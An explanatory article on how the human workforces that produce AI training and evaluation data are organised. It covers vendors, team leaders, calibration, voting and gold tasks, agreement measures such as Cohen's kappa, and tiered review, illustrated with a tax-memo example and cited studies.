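# Team leaders, peer review and promotion in the human workforces that train AI

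## How human data work for AI is organised

Human data work is the paid work of making and checking the material that AI developers use to train and test their models. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is trained first on large amounts of existing text, and then on a much smaller amount of material that people have written, labelled or graded for the purpose. The people who do this work are called annotators. Developers such as OpenAI and Meta buy much of this material from vendors, which are companies that recruit annotators, assign them tasks and sell the results.

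Vendors recruit some annotators as generalists, who need no specialist knowledge, and others as experts, such as physicians, lawyers or mathematicians. On simple tasks, a vendor can treat annotators as interchangeable and use a computer to compare their answers. On harder tasks, vendors often put people in tiers, with some writing or labelling, others reviewing that work, and team leaders training and directing both groups.

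Vendors publish little about how they run these tiers. Much of what outsiders know comes from workers who talk to journalists under pseudonyms, and most figures for workforce size come from the vendors' marketing.

### What annotators make

The oldest product is the label, a short answer about a piece of existing material. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a former online tutor called Ernest, listened to minute-long clips of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when someone started and stopped speaking.

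In a comparison, an annotator judges which of a model's answers to the same question is better. For example, an annotator shown two drafts of a resignation letter might prefer the shorter one and note that the other invents a reason for leaving. According to Contrary Research, which writes for investors, annotators at Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, record which answer is better and explain why. Developers then train the model to give the kind of answer that people preferred, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

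Experts also write whole tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a test of professional tax work with 50 simulated settings and 1,789 files. In Surge AI's example, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention the deadline. Sellers must have lived in the property for two of the previous five years, so Anna would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

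A grading rubric is a checklist that defines a good answer to one task. A rubric for Anna's question might have a line for the $250,000 limit and another, worth more points, for the August 2027 deadline. Rubrics became a large business because few kinds of work can be tested automatically. A computer can check whether a program runs, but Dzieza points out that nothing comparable exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers now pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. Some of the workers in that investigation wrote rubrics and some graded other people's rubrics. Others wrote the ideal answer, called the "golden output", or a "reasoning trace", which gives every step towards that answer as if a chatbot were thinking to itself.

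### From the developer to the annotator and back

The developer first decides what its model does badly, then agrees with a vendor on what data to collect. Annotators label or write the items by following guidelines, which are written instructions based on that agreement.

The vendor then recruits the workers. Katya, a writer whom Dzieza interviewed, answered an advert from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to the vendor Mercor. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera. Weeks later, Mercor offered her a contract on condition that she accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer. It added her to a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. For each item, they wrote a request that someone might put to a chatbot, the ideal response, and then a rubric for that response. An item took several hours and then went to other workers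 for review. The vendor delivers the items that pass review to the developer, whose engineers use them to train a model or keep them to test it.

More people work on some items. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers or consultants role-plays a company and produces a hundred or more documents, such as slide decks and financial forecasts. A different team uses those documents to write "stumpers", which are requests that the current model fails on, and then writes a rubric and an ideal answer for each one.

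Katya never learned whose model she was training. Managers spoke only of "the client", and contracts forbid workers who find out the name from telling even their colleagues. This secrecy means that an annotator who doubts an instruction cannot ask the developer's staff about it, so the question and its answer have to pass through the vendor's staff. Projects can also end suddenly. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she joined and cancelled it within about a week of that.

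### Platforms, outsourcing firms and expert networks

On an open microtask platform, a customer posts small tasks and anyone with an account can take them, usually for very little money each. Software hands out the work and shuts out people who do it badly, with no supervisor involved. Amazon opened the best-known example, Mechanical Turk, in 2005, and by 2013 researchers were calling for career ladders in this kind of work. Toloka, a Dutch company that began as a microtask platform in 2014, still gives freelancers labelling, translation and transcription work, though it now works mainly with experts such as physicists and lawyers. iMerit competes with open platforms, but its *Expert Data Annotation*, a sales article for verified experts, concedes that the open model still works for many uses.

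iMerit itself grew up around the managed team, in which an outsourcing firm employs annotators and puts team leaders over them. The American company EXL has acquired it, and Ananthu (2026), in *iMerit’s Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India’s data annotation jobs*, describes Indian workers moving from routine labelling into model evaluation and red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Another current firm, Firstsource, reports more than 36,000 full-time staff and a pool of 412,000 experts in *The expert, not the crowd*, and offers to bring in 1,000 raters within a week. Firstsource also runs customer service and back-office work for other companies, so only some of those 36,000 people will be annotators.

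A managed team can depend heavily on one customer. In April 2026 Sama, for years one of the best-known firms of this type, announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, 2026, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*). By November it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits, according to a letter to its creditors (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

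In a remote network, experts work from home as contractors, one project at a time. They have no guaranteed hours, but they do have human supervisors, at least in principle. Early recruits told Dzieza that Mercor appealed to them partly because they could ask a person questions, whereas other platforms had left them to an opaque algorithm. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as the main go-betweens, with pay that can reach $150 an hour or more. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, and DataAnnotation to Surge AI.

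Mercor advertises more than 5 million experts, but only about 30,000 of them work in a given week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that these 30,000 share more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $930 each per week, or about ten hours' work at the $95 average hourly rate Mercor quotes. For many people, the work is presumably part-time or intermittent. Pay also varies widely, and Dzieza met Mercor annotators whose projects paid $21 and then $16 an hour.

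Mercor's accounts fit these figures fairly well. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a financial document that the news site The Information obtained in July 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year, which implies contractor pay of about $3.7 million a day, close to the company's own figure. Mercor has since raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (TrustList, *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*).

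Figures for its rivals are rougher. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, also investor research, reports that Surge AI has about 50,000 expert contractors and had an estimated $1.2 billion of revenue in 2024, from around a dozen AI laboratories. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates but has not published how many are active.

Mercor has a little over 400 employees, or about one for every 75 contractors working in a given week, and some of those employees must be engineers or salespeople. They cannot read all the work contractors submit, so software or other contractors must do most of the checking.

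### Voting and gold tasks

When answers are short, software can do a good deal of it. With voting, the vendor gives the same item to several annotators, who do not see each other's answers, and keeps the answer that most of them gave. Suppose each annotator gets a yes-or-no question right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

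P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.896, and five annotators reach 0.942. The improvement depends on annotators being right more than half the time and making mistakes independently. On a question with a tempting wrong answer, where p is 0.4, three votes give 0.352, which is worse than asking one person. Mistakes are not independent if everyone misreads the guidelines in the same way.

A gold task is an item whose answer the vendor already knows. The vendor mixes gold tasks with ordinary ones so that annotators cannot tell them apart, and removes people who miss too many. Twenty are enough to tell a careful annotator from a careless one. On yes-or-no questions, an annotator who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, compared with about 96% for one who is right nine times in ten.

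An entrance exam applies the same idea before the work starts, and in 2024 Surge AI told customers they could set one. According to Sacra, Surge also monitors accuracy on gold tasks, agreement between annotators and a "trust score" for each worker, all in real time. So an expert network still uses these checks where they work.

### Why these checks fail on long answers

If three tax accountants answer Anna's question, they will write three memos, perhaps without a sentence in common, and all three may be right. A computer can count yes-or-no answers, but it can't take a majority vote of memos. Somebody has to do a reviewer's job by reading them and deciding which are sound.

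Gold tasks have much the same problem. The vendor can prepare a reference answer, but the annotator's answer will differ from it, and only a reader who knows tax law can tell whether the difference is an error. Long tasks also leave too few chances to test each annotator. Someone who finishes two tasks a day would have to spend two full working weeks on gold tasks to complete twenty.

Duplicating work also adds cost. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target time for one item had been eight hours, before managers cut it to five and then to three and a half. At Mercor's average of $95 an hour, an eight-hour item costs $760. Three independent versions cost $2,280, and the vendor still needs someone to choose between them. One version and an hour of review cost $855. The hour is a guess, and a careful check of expert work could well take longer, but at equal pay the review would have to take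 16 hours to cost as much as the two extra versions.

The older methods still work for some tasks. A mathematics problem that ends in a number has an answer key, and a computer can run a program against tests. Rubrics also make some of the older methods usable again, because "does the memo mention the August 2027 deadline?" is a yes-or-no question on which three people can vote. But the result is only as good as the rubric, which is a long free-form document. If the rubric omits the deadline, three graders will agree that a memo without it is complete. This is presumably one reason why some of the workers in Dzieza's investigation only grade rubrics.

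When software cannot compare the answers, a vendor needs people who can assess them and a way to check that those people assess them well. This is the main technical reason for tiers.

### Who does what

Job titles vary from vendor to vendor, but in a project with two layers of checking an item travels roughly like this:

AI developer (order) → vendor (guidelines) → annotator → reviewer → auditor → AI developer (delivered data)

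The annotator writes or labels the item. The reviewer reads individual items and accepts, corrects or returns them. The auditor rechecks a sample of what the reviewer has passed, which tests the reviewer as much as the annotator. A team leader trains, instructs and monitors a group of annotators or reviewers, but items need not pass through the team leader. Each layer of checking between the annotator and the delivered data is called a review tier. A small project may have only one tier, and the same person may hold more than one role.

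The easiest measure to compute of how well these people do their jobs is agreement, which is how often annotators give the same answer. It requires only the answers themselves. Measuring correctness, which is how often the answers are right, also requires knowing the truth, or at least having someone whose judgement can stand in for it.

Some agreement is luck. If two annotators each mark 90% of items "safe" at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read a word. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

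κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random annotators have a kappa of about 0, and two who always match have a kappa of 1. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Two graders who misunderstand the five-year rule in the same way can reach a kappa of 1 and be wrong every time the rule matters. An accountant who correctly notices Anna's deadline when the others miss it will lower the group's agreement.

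## Team leaders and what they decide

An accountant working on Anna's question might find no rule in the guidelines about whether every memo has to mention the August 2027 deadline. In most tiered projects, she would ask her team leader. If the team leader tells the group to mention every deadline, that decision applies to all the memos they write from then on, whereas a reviewer who returns her memo decides only about that one. An auditor can only check afterwards whether people followed the team leader's instruction.

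The vendor's project manager answers to the client. Mercor calls this role "strategic project lead". According to its 2025 advert, *Strategic Project Lead (SPL)*, these leads run projects with more than 1,000 contributors and are the main contact for the AI laboratories that buy the data. Mercor wants people from consulting, finance or start-ups, and does not ask for a particular academic subject.

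Team leaders usually need to know the subject. AITraining.jobs' *Swedish Team Lead at SuperAnnotate (SME), up to $60/hr* is a job-board listing from December 2026 for an hourly contractor. Applicants need native or near-native Swedish, a relevant degree and at least three years' experience of writing, editing or similar work. The employer, a subsidiary of the vendor SuperAnnotate, also calls the post "quality assurance lead" and lists spot-checks of finished items among the duties, so this leader is partly an auditor. An advert is evidence of what a vendor wants from its leaders, but not of what they do day to day.

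Few vendors publish the size of their teams, but researchers have described some. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The Buenos Aires company had about 200 workers in four teams, each with a project manager and several team leaders. If "several" means three to five, each leader had about 10 to 17 people. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which two leads supervised 12 annotators who marked chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe.

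If each leader had six annotators, the 30,000 contractors who work for Mercor each week would need 5,000 leaders, about twelve times the company's entire staff. So either most of its leaders must be contractors, or they must lead far larger groups.

### From the first briefing to removal

A leader's work starts with onboarding. At the Sofia company, a worker whom Miceli and colleagues call Ali led five annotators who outlined damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. His title was project manager, but he mostly did the work of a team leader. The founder, Eva, explained the client's instructions in English, and Ali translated them into Arabic for those who needed it. The annotators then tried the task in the office while he walked around answering questions. SuperAnnotate's Swedish leader does the same job on scheduled calls.

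Team leaders also run calibration, which is training that brings annotators' judgements into line with the guidelines or with the leader's reading of them. In NVIDIA's project, the leads rechecked a random 15 of every hundred items two or three times a week and sent annotators corrections with short explanations. Every two weeks they held compulsory group training on common discrepancies. Between batches of data, annotators had at least one full working day to correct their own labels without looking at anyone else's.

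Other projects calibrate annotators before the main work begins. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, describes a compulsory phase in which annotators received individual reports on their errors and discussed them as a group. Annotators who agree on easy practice items may still read the guidelines differently. *Thomson* (2026) includes advice to fill the practice batch with difficult cases and to choose a neutral expert beforehand to break any deadlock between two annotators.

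In small teams, calibration can be more like a discussion among colleagues. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand video and sound, had a team of five. Two master's students annotated, two people with doctorates reviewed, and a research scientist oversaw them. They took their disagreements to a weekly meeting and checked their reasoning against the guidelines and the recording.

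The leader also answers questions between meetings. Ali did this in the project's Slack channel, and the Swedish leader would do it on Discord. An answer in a private message reaches only one person, so NVIDIA's leads also kept a sheet of common questions with example answers. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI models sound in 47 languages, held two or three live question sessions a week for its expert annotators and one a week for its vendor's annotators. Both groups could also enter difficult cases in a shared log.

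When the guidelines don't answer a question, the team leader has to make a rule. In Buenos Aires, Miceli and colleagues watched a team count the vehicles entering a petrol station in an hour of video. The potential client had left the categories to the team. People soon lost count, so the leader suggested agreeing on categories first, and they settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then someone asked whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. The leader and a quality analyst approved additions as they came up.

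Elisabeth, a reviewer at the company, told the researchers that she took annotators' questions to the team leader if she couldn't answer them herself. The leader could pass them to the quality department, which could ask the client. Each step takes time, so a leader has a reason to settle questions without passing them on.

Leaders also keep people working, usually to targets that others have set. Ali checked each annotator's progress daily. The Swedish leader has to message people who have stopped working to encourage them to start again. If those people are contractors, as the leader is, these messages are relevant to whether they are really employees. The pressure comes from higher up. Mercor's examples of client requests include bringing in 1,000 contributors within three days and getting ten or more hours of good data from each within 48 hours. That is at least 10,000 hours of work in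 two days, which leaves little time for calibration.

Removing workers is the team leader's least documented duty. In the listing on AITraining.jobs, the leader reports recurring problems and flags people who are unavailable, but has no stated power to dismiss anyone. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quality team at the vendor Centific used annotators' scores to decide whom to retrain, remove or give more work. A leader without the title can have much the same power. Ali chose the annotators for the car project. The company paid its freelancers by the picture, so anyone he left out earned nothing from it.

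### Whether calibration makes labels more correct

In a Centific project, annotators marked personal information, such as passport and tax numbers, in texts from 13 combinations of language and country. Between the pilot, training and production phases, the quality team analysed mistakes, retrained annotators and rewrote the guidelines. Meena and colleagues measured recall, here meaning how often annotators found and correctly named all the personal information in a text. Recall rose from 0.106 in the pilot to 0.959 in production for Brazilian Portuguese, and from 0.022 to 0.970 for European Portuguese. It fell slightly for Dutch in the Netherlands and for both versions of Chinese.

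These gains are very large, but the Portuguese pilots had only about 50 and 25 texts. The guidelines also improved along with the annotators, so training doesn't account for all of the gains. A more serious problem is that the correct answers came from Centific's own reviewers, who chose the better of two annotators' submissions and amended it where necessary. Strictly, then, the rise in recall means that annotators came to agree more with the reviewers.

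On this task, agreement and correctness probably rose together. Amazon gives its cloud customers an access key and a secret key, and an annotator who confuses them is wrong. A good trainer can correct that mistake, which raises both agreement and correctness. Training may not raise both when the trainer's own answer is in doubt.

NVIDIA's task had more such cases, and its annotators agreed about 74% of the time despite the regular training. That figure alone can't separate the effect of the meetings from the difficulty of the items.

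### The case for a leader's rulings

The usual argument for letting a team leader make rulings is that the guidelines are ambiguous, the leader knows better than the annotators what the client wants, and consistent labels are more useful than varied ones. If all of this is true, annotators should follow a ruling even when they think it is mistaken.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote. Answer A gives the main arguments on each side and stops. Answer B gives the same arguments and concludes that the case for lowering the voting age is stronger. The guidelines tell annotators to choose the more helpful answer and to prefer "balanced" answers on political topics. The annotators disagree, and the team leader rules that a balanced answer never takes a side, so annotators should choose A.

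The guidelines are ambiguous, because "balanced" could mean reaching no conclusion or being fair to both sides before reaching one. But Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish unclear instructions from four other sources of trouble. The annotator may make a mistake, the item may lack necessary information, the answer may depend on personal values, or the annotator may be unsuited to the task, as when an AI model answers a question about human preferences.

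Some of these apply to the voting question too. The user hasn't named a country, and sixteen-year-olds can already vote in Austria. Two annotators who accept the leader's definition may still disagree about whether answer A is fair to the opponents of change, because their politics differ. The leader can settle that disagreement as well, but the label will then reflect the leader's politics.

One way to tell these cases apart is to give annotators the same item again some weeks later. Someone who gives the same minority answer twice probably holds a different view, while someone who changes answers may have been guessing. Harvey and colleagues recommend this check but found it rare, citing a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported using it.

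Whether a leader knows more than the annotators about what the client wants depends on the project. Leaders can at least ask the quality department, and they hear questions from the whole group, so they have a better idea of where the guidelines fail. But Ali didn't know what the car photographs were for, and Eva believed, without being sure, that the client was building an app for insurance claims. On the petrol-station project, the quality analyst, Nati, told the researchers that her team tried "to guess what the client would value the most". At Mercor, where annotators often don't know whose model they are training, a leader who is also a contractor may know little more than they do.

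This matters for the voting question because the value of consistency depends on what the developer wants. Developers often turn comparisons into scores using a formula in which the chance that people prefer A depends on the difference between the scores of the two answers, a and b:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If 60 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the team leader's ruling leads 95 of them to choose A, the difference rises to ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which makes a mild preference look about seven times stronger. This improves the data if the developer wants its chatbot to stay out of politics, since the 40 votes for B were mistakes about its policy, but spoils the data if the developer wants to know what users like. A leader who doesn't know which the developer wants can't tell whether the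 added consistency is useful.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against consistency in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers. They argue that much agreement comes from discipline, because annotators who depart from instructions risk losing pay. They also cite a study of Twitter posts from Chicago in which local people marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. If a leader had calibrated both groups to the students' standard, nobody would have noticed the difference. They openly argue for preserving disagreement, so their review is better evidence that enforcing agreement can hide such differences than of how often it does.

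### When everyone makes the leader's mistake

Even where a question has a right answer, a ruling changes what a vendor can find out from its annotators. Suppose three people each answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 5% wrong, independently of the others. A majority vote fails only when at least two of them are wrong about the same item:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. Now suppose that the annotators make no errors of their own, but all three follow a mistaken ruling from their leader that covers 5% of the items.

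| Per 10,000 items | Independent mistakes | Mistaken ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from each annotator | 500 | 500 |
| Items on which the three disagree | 1,425 | 0 |
| Wrong answers after a majority vote | about 73 | 500 |

The group that never disagrees delivers nearly seven times as many errors as the other, so a client who judged the two groups by agreement would choose the worse one.

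Rulings can still help, because the items that prompt questions are presumably the ones on which unguided annotators do badly. If three annotators would each be right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 65% of the time, and a leader who rules correctly more than two-thirds of the time would do better on average. If each would be right 80% of the time, the vote would be right about 90% of the time, and few leaders would beat it. A leader's wrong ruling about a common type of item also spoils every item of that type.

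Software that looks for disagreement won't find such a block. Gold tasks will, but only if someone other than the leader supplies the answers. SuperAnnotate's Swedish leader has to train people and also create "honeypots", another word for gold tasks. If the leader misunderstands a guideline, annotators who share the misunderstanding will pass and any who read the guideline correctly will fail. *MENLO* used a safer method, comparing the vendor's labels with gold labels from a separate group of experts to look for systematic misreadings.

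A project can also settle most questions in writing before the main work begins. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), ten annotators from a vendor labelled the same sample of about 50 items, and the researchers used their questions to clarify the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset without seeing one another's answers. A mistaken clarification would still mislead all the annotators, but the client could find it in the guidelines. The client may never see a ruling made in a Slack thread.

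### Whose categories annotators apply

In the work that Miceli and colleagues observed, clients set most of the categories and team leaders passed them on. One project at a company in Sofia was for a client building facial recognition for mobile phones. The instructions, sent in a short email, were to draw a box around every face and choose a sex, an age group and an ethnicity. The ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Almost all the workers at the Sofia company were refugees from the Middle East, and none of these categories clearly applied to them, except possibly Caucasian.

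The researchers asked Ali how he could tell from a photograph that someone was over 65. He zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said that everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him a question about the project. When the researchers asked what happened if people were unsure, Eva said the company would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say".

Miceli and colleagues describe this as imposition, borrowing the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people with authority can make their own classifications seem natural. At both companies, people settled doubts more often by asking a superior than by talking to colleagues. When the researchers asked what quality meant, people essentially said it was doing what the client expected. Elisabeth remembered a project where she was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded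 that she had been wrong all along. Neither company recorded who had decided what, or why.

The fieldwork shows how a client's categories come to be treated as the correct answers, but the researchers did not measure how many labels were wrong. They chose companies that recruit from poor and vulnerable groups partly because they expected tensions over power to be clearer there. The Buenos Aires company paid $1.70 an hour. A physician or lawyer earning fifty times that may be more willing to argue with a team leader, although a contractor without guaranteed hours also risks losing work.

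Instructions from above don't cover everything either. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a study based on interviews with freelance and outsourced workers and observation of their work, found that annotators' backgrounds affect how they label people's identities. When the client's instructions leave such matters open, social biases can enter the data unintentionally. The label reflects someone's view whether or not a team leader rules on it, but a ruling makes it possible to trace that view to a person.

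### When agreement becomes the target

Researchers who manage annotation projects, like vendors, feel pressure to make annotators agree. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers in North America, nine of whom had managed annotation projects. Most of the managers calculated agreement and tried to raise it, though several acknowledged that high agreement did not mean the labels were correct. They felt they needed a high agreement score for outsiders to take their data seriously. One described a gap between "what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

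Another interviewee had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman's sexual behaviour. Lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupt one another, and the team couldn't agree on whether an interrupted exchange counted as one reference or three. They decided to label longer passages, which raised agreement. But a passage with three references now counted once, so the labels recorded less of what the team wanted to study. The interviewee pointed out that repetition affects how people hear a claim.

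A leader who treats agreement as the goal can also wrongly blame annotators when they disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which managers took widespread disagreement as proof of carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, replacing the annotators would not fix it.

These interviews covered only ten people, none of whom worked for a vendor. Still, a vendor's team leader has at least as strong a reason to seek agreement, because clients can check agreement more easily than correctness.

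### The managers' reply

Managers answer that labels without guidance are unusable. Eva told Miceli and colleagues that problems in labelling rarely come from laziness. Two careful people can disagree about where a scratch on a car ends and how serious it is, and a model trained on both people's labels will learn to label inconsistently. Many such questions have no correct answer, so a leader can't get them wrong, but the team still has to follow one rule. If half the team count an SUV as a car and half don't, the totals are worthless.

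Practitioners in other fields agree. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study about data for self-driving vehicles, an expert advises annotators to take unclear cases to specialists, and teams to document difficult examples and refine them over time. Annotators often want guidance too. The petrol-station team worried about not knowing what the client expected, and Elisabeth said they were "not really used to this kind of ambiguity". Other workers found their jobs easier with clear instructions and fewer categories, especially under tight deadlines. Miceli and colleagues accept that hierarchy helped orient people as well as constraining them.

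This is a good reason to have rulings, but it doesn't justify leaving them unrecorded or forcing every item into a category. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) advises teams to document even small instructions, such as which objects to ignore, so that users of the data know what they can rely on. It also recommends an "uncertain" category, because annotators without one may pick at random or follow their own biases, and those errors are hard to find later.

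NVIDIA's project had such a category, called "Needs Caution", for conversations that might or might not be harmful. It was the majority label on 3,840 of the 29,048 examples that people annotated, or about 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe in their experiments, but a developer that wants a stricter filter can count them as unsafe without having them labeled again. On the voting question, annotators could have a third option, "both acceptable", and the developer could then decide whether its chatbot may take sides.

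## Tiered review: how submitted work is checked and corrected

After annotators receive their team leader's instructions and submit work, reviewers check it in one or more layers, called review tiers. A project may send only some of its items for review.

### The path of an item

Suppose the accountant finishes her memo for Anna and submits it with a rubric. Software first checks simple things, such as whether the files open and every line of the rubric has a points value. The memo then waits until a reviewer takes it.

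The reviewer can accept the memo, correct it or return it with comments. If the memo leaves out the August 2027 deadline, the reviewer could add a sentence in two minutes, while returning it takes more of the accountant's time and requires a second review. But an accountant who never sees the correction will probably leave out the deadline next time too, so returning work can be worth the extra time.

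In a project with two tiers, a second reviewer reads the accepted version. An auditor may recheck it as part of a sample. The vendor then delivers it in a batch, and the AI developer's staff may test some of the batch before accepting the rest.

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example of tiered review. The vendor LILT had programmers write 300 coding tasks in their native languages, such as fitting Japanese log messages into a terminal 40 columns wide. Whenever a programmer saved a new version, scripts checked the files and ran the programmer's solution against the tests. A language model then checked, among other things, whether the English translation matched the original instructions. People reviewed only the tasks that passed both steps, so they spent no time on tasks that didn't run.

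The first human reviewer rechecked the automated results and judged whether a programmer might really face such a problem. A more senior reviewer then repeated the review independently and looked for overlap with existing tasks. LILT rejected about 25% of the tasks it reviewed. Its tracking software logged every action, whereas the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia kept no record of who decided what.

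Tiers can also check different things. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a test of professional work from 44 occupations. A generalist first checked that a task met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation then checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the files provided, and a third reviewer worked with the author until the task was good enough. Each of the 1,320 tasks had at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI's researchers in effect acted as auditors, regularly rechecking tasks that reviewers had signed off.

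When a problem has a single right answer, a reviewer can solve it instead of reading someone else's solution. Scale's *Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes this process for PhD-level problems. A second expert solves the problem without seeing the first expert's answer, the two discuss any difference, and another person makes a final check. Solving the problem takes longer than reading a solution, but a reviewer who reads a plausible wrong answer first may come to believe it.

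Reviewers often check an item more than once. In *Finch* (2025), a test of finance and accounting work in spreadsheets, about 40% of the tasks were revised at least once, and more than 20 tasks went through three or more rounds of checking. One of the five annotators worked only as a reviewer, and the other four reviewed part-time.

### Which items to review

Reviewing everything is expensive, so a vendor may review only part of the work, either a random sample or the items it thinks are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 memos, 100 of which contain a serious mistake, and its reviewers find four out of five mistakes in the memos they read. Suppose also that the 200 memos that look worst contain half of the mistakes.

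| Design | Reviews | Mistakes found | Mistakes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Review a random 200 | 200 | 16 | 84 |
| Review the 200 that look worst | 200 | 40 | 60 |

If each review takes an hour at Mercor's average rate of $95, the first design costs $95,000 and the other two cost $19,000 each.

Full review makes most sense for tests, because they are usually small and one faulty task distorts every score that depends on it. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of personal tasks such as moving apartments or finding childcare. Each of its 169 tasks went through at least three rounds of human review. Reviewing a million training comparisons three times each would take three million reviews.

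Checking a random sample of the work removes few mistakes, but it lets the vendor estimate how many remain. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test built by experts from Mercor's marketplace, people who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks redid 96 of the 480 from scratch. They found minor problems in 10% of those. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 18%. The team applied the corrections to the rest of the dataset, which would fix problems of the same kind but not new ones.

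*APEX-Accounting* (2026) combined one expert review of every task with a second manual review of roughly 5% of those approved. The second review mostly tested the first. Independent experts also redid 20 tasks and found a disagreement that affected 3 of the 276 lines in the rubrics.

The third design depends on predicting which items are bad. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading information affects language models, two other models screened every question and flagged 266. A person checked each flagged question and excluded 64, about one in four. Two annotators then examined a sample of 150 finished questions, which provided most of the evidence about what the screening had missed. Both approved 149 of them.

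*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports much larger savings on two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in logic. About 42% of the items in each were wrong. With help from language models, a person could bring both datasets to 90% accuracy by reviewing 20% of one and 5% of the other. Correcting 5% of the items by hand can raise accuracy from 58% to 63% at most, so software must have corrected most of the other errors as well as choosing what the person should review.

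### Argonaut, a hierarchy from the early 2010s

The best documented commercial system for predicting bad items is more than ten years old. It was used by Locu, an American start-up that later became part of the web company GoDaddy. Locu collected restaurant menus and other price lists from small businesses' websites. Software extracted the text, and people corrected it. A menu the software had read well needed only approval, while one it had read badly could take up to three hours to correct. Locu also used the corrected lists to retrain its software, so these workers were annotators as well as data-entry staff.

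*Reducing Error in Context-Sensitive Crowdsourced Tasks* (Haas, Greenstein and colleagues, 2013) gave an early account of the hierarchy, and *Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) described it in full. By then the system had been running for almost three years and had processed 1.3 million tasks, which took more than half a million hours of work.

About 300 people worked in it, though the number sometimes rose to almost 1,000. Some 78% were entry-level workers, 12% were reviewers and 10% were top reviewers, who mostly checked other reviewers. Counting both kinds, there was one reviewer for every three or four entry-level workers. A single Manager, promoted from the best reviewers, oversaw them all. He answered 10 to 20 emails a day and sent another 5 to 10 about specific problems in people's work. He also wrote training documents and recommended promotions and demotions, but he did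 not hire people or end their contracts. His job resembled a team leader's, but he was responsible for about 300 people, compared with perhaps 10 to 17 for a team leader in Buenos Aires.

Locu built this structure gradually, starting with about 20 freelancers from the marketplace oDesk and one employee who reviewed their work. As Locu promoted the best freelancers to reviewer, the employee came to review only the reviewers, and eventually the company's staff contacted the workers only about software bugs.

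A new worker spent several days studying a guide and then took a quiz. During a four-week trial, reviewers checked every task the worker completed and edited it, commented on it or sent it back. After the trial, they reviewed a smaller share of the worker's tasks as the quality rose. Few current projects could follow this schedule if they resemble Katya's at Mercor, which ended within about ten days of her joining.

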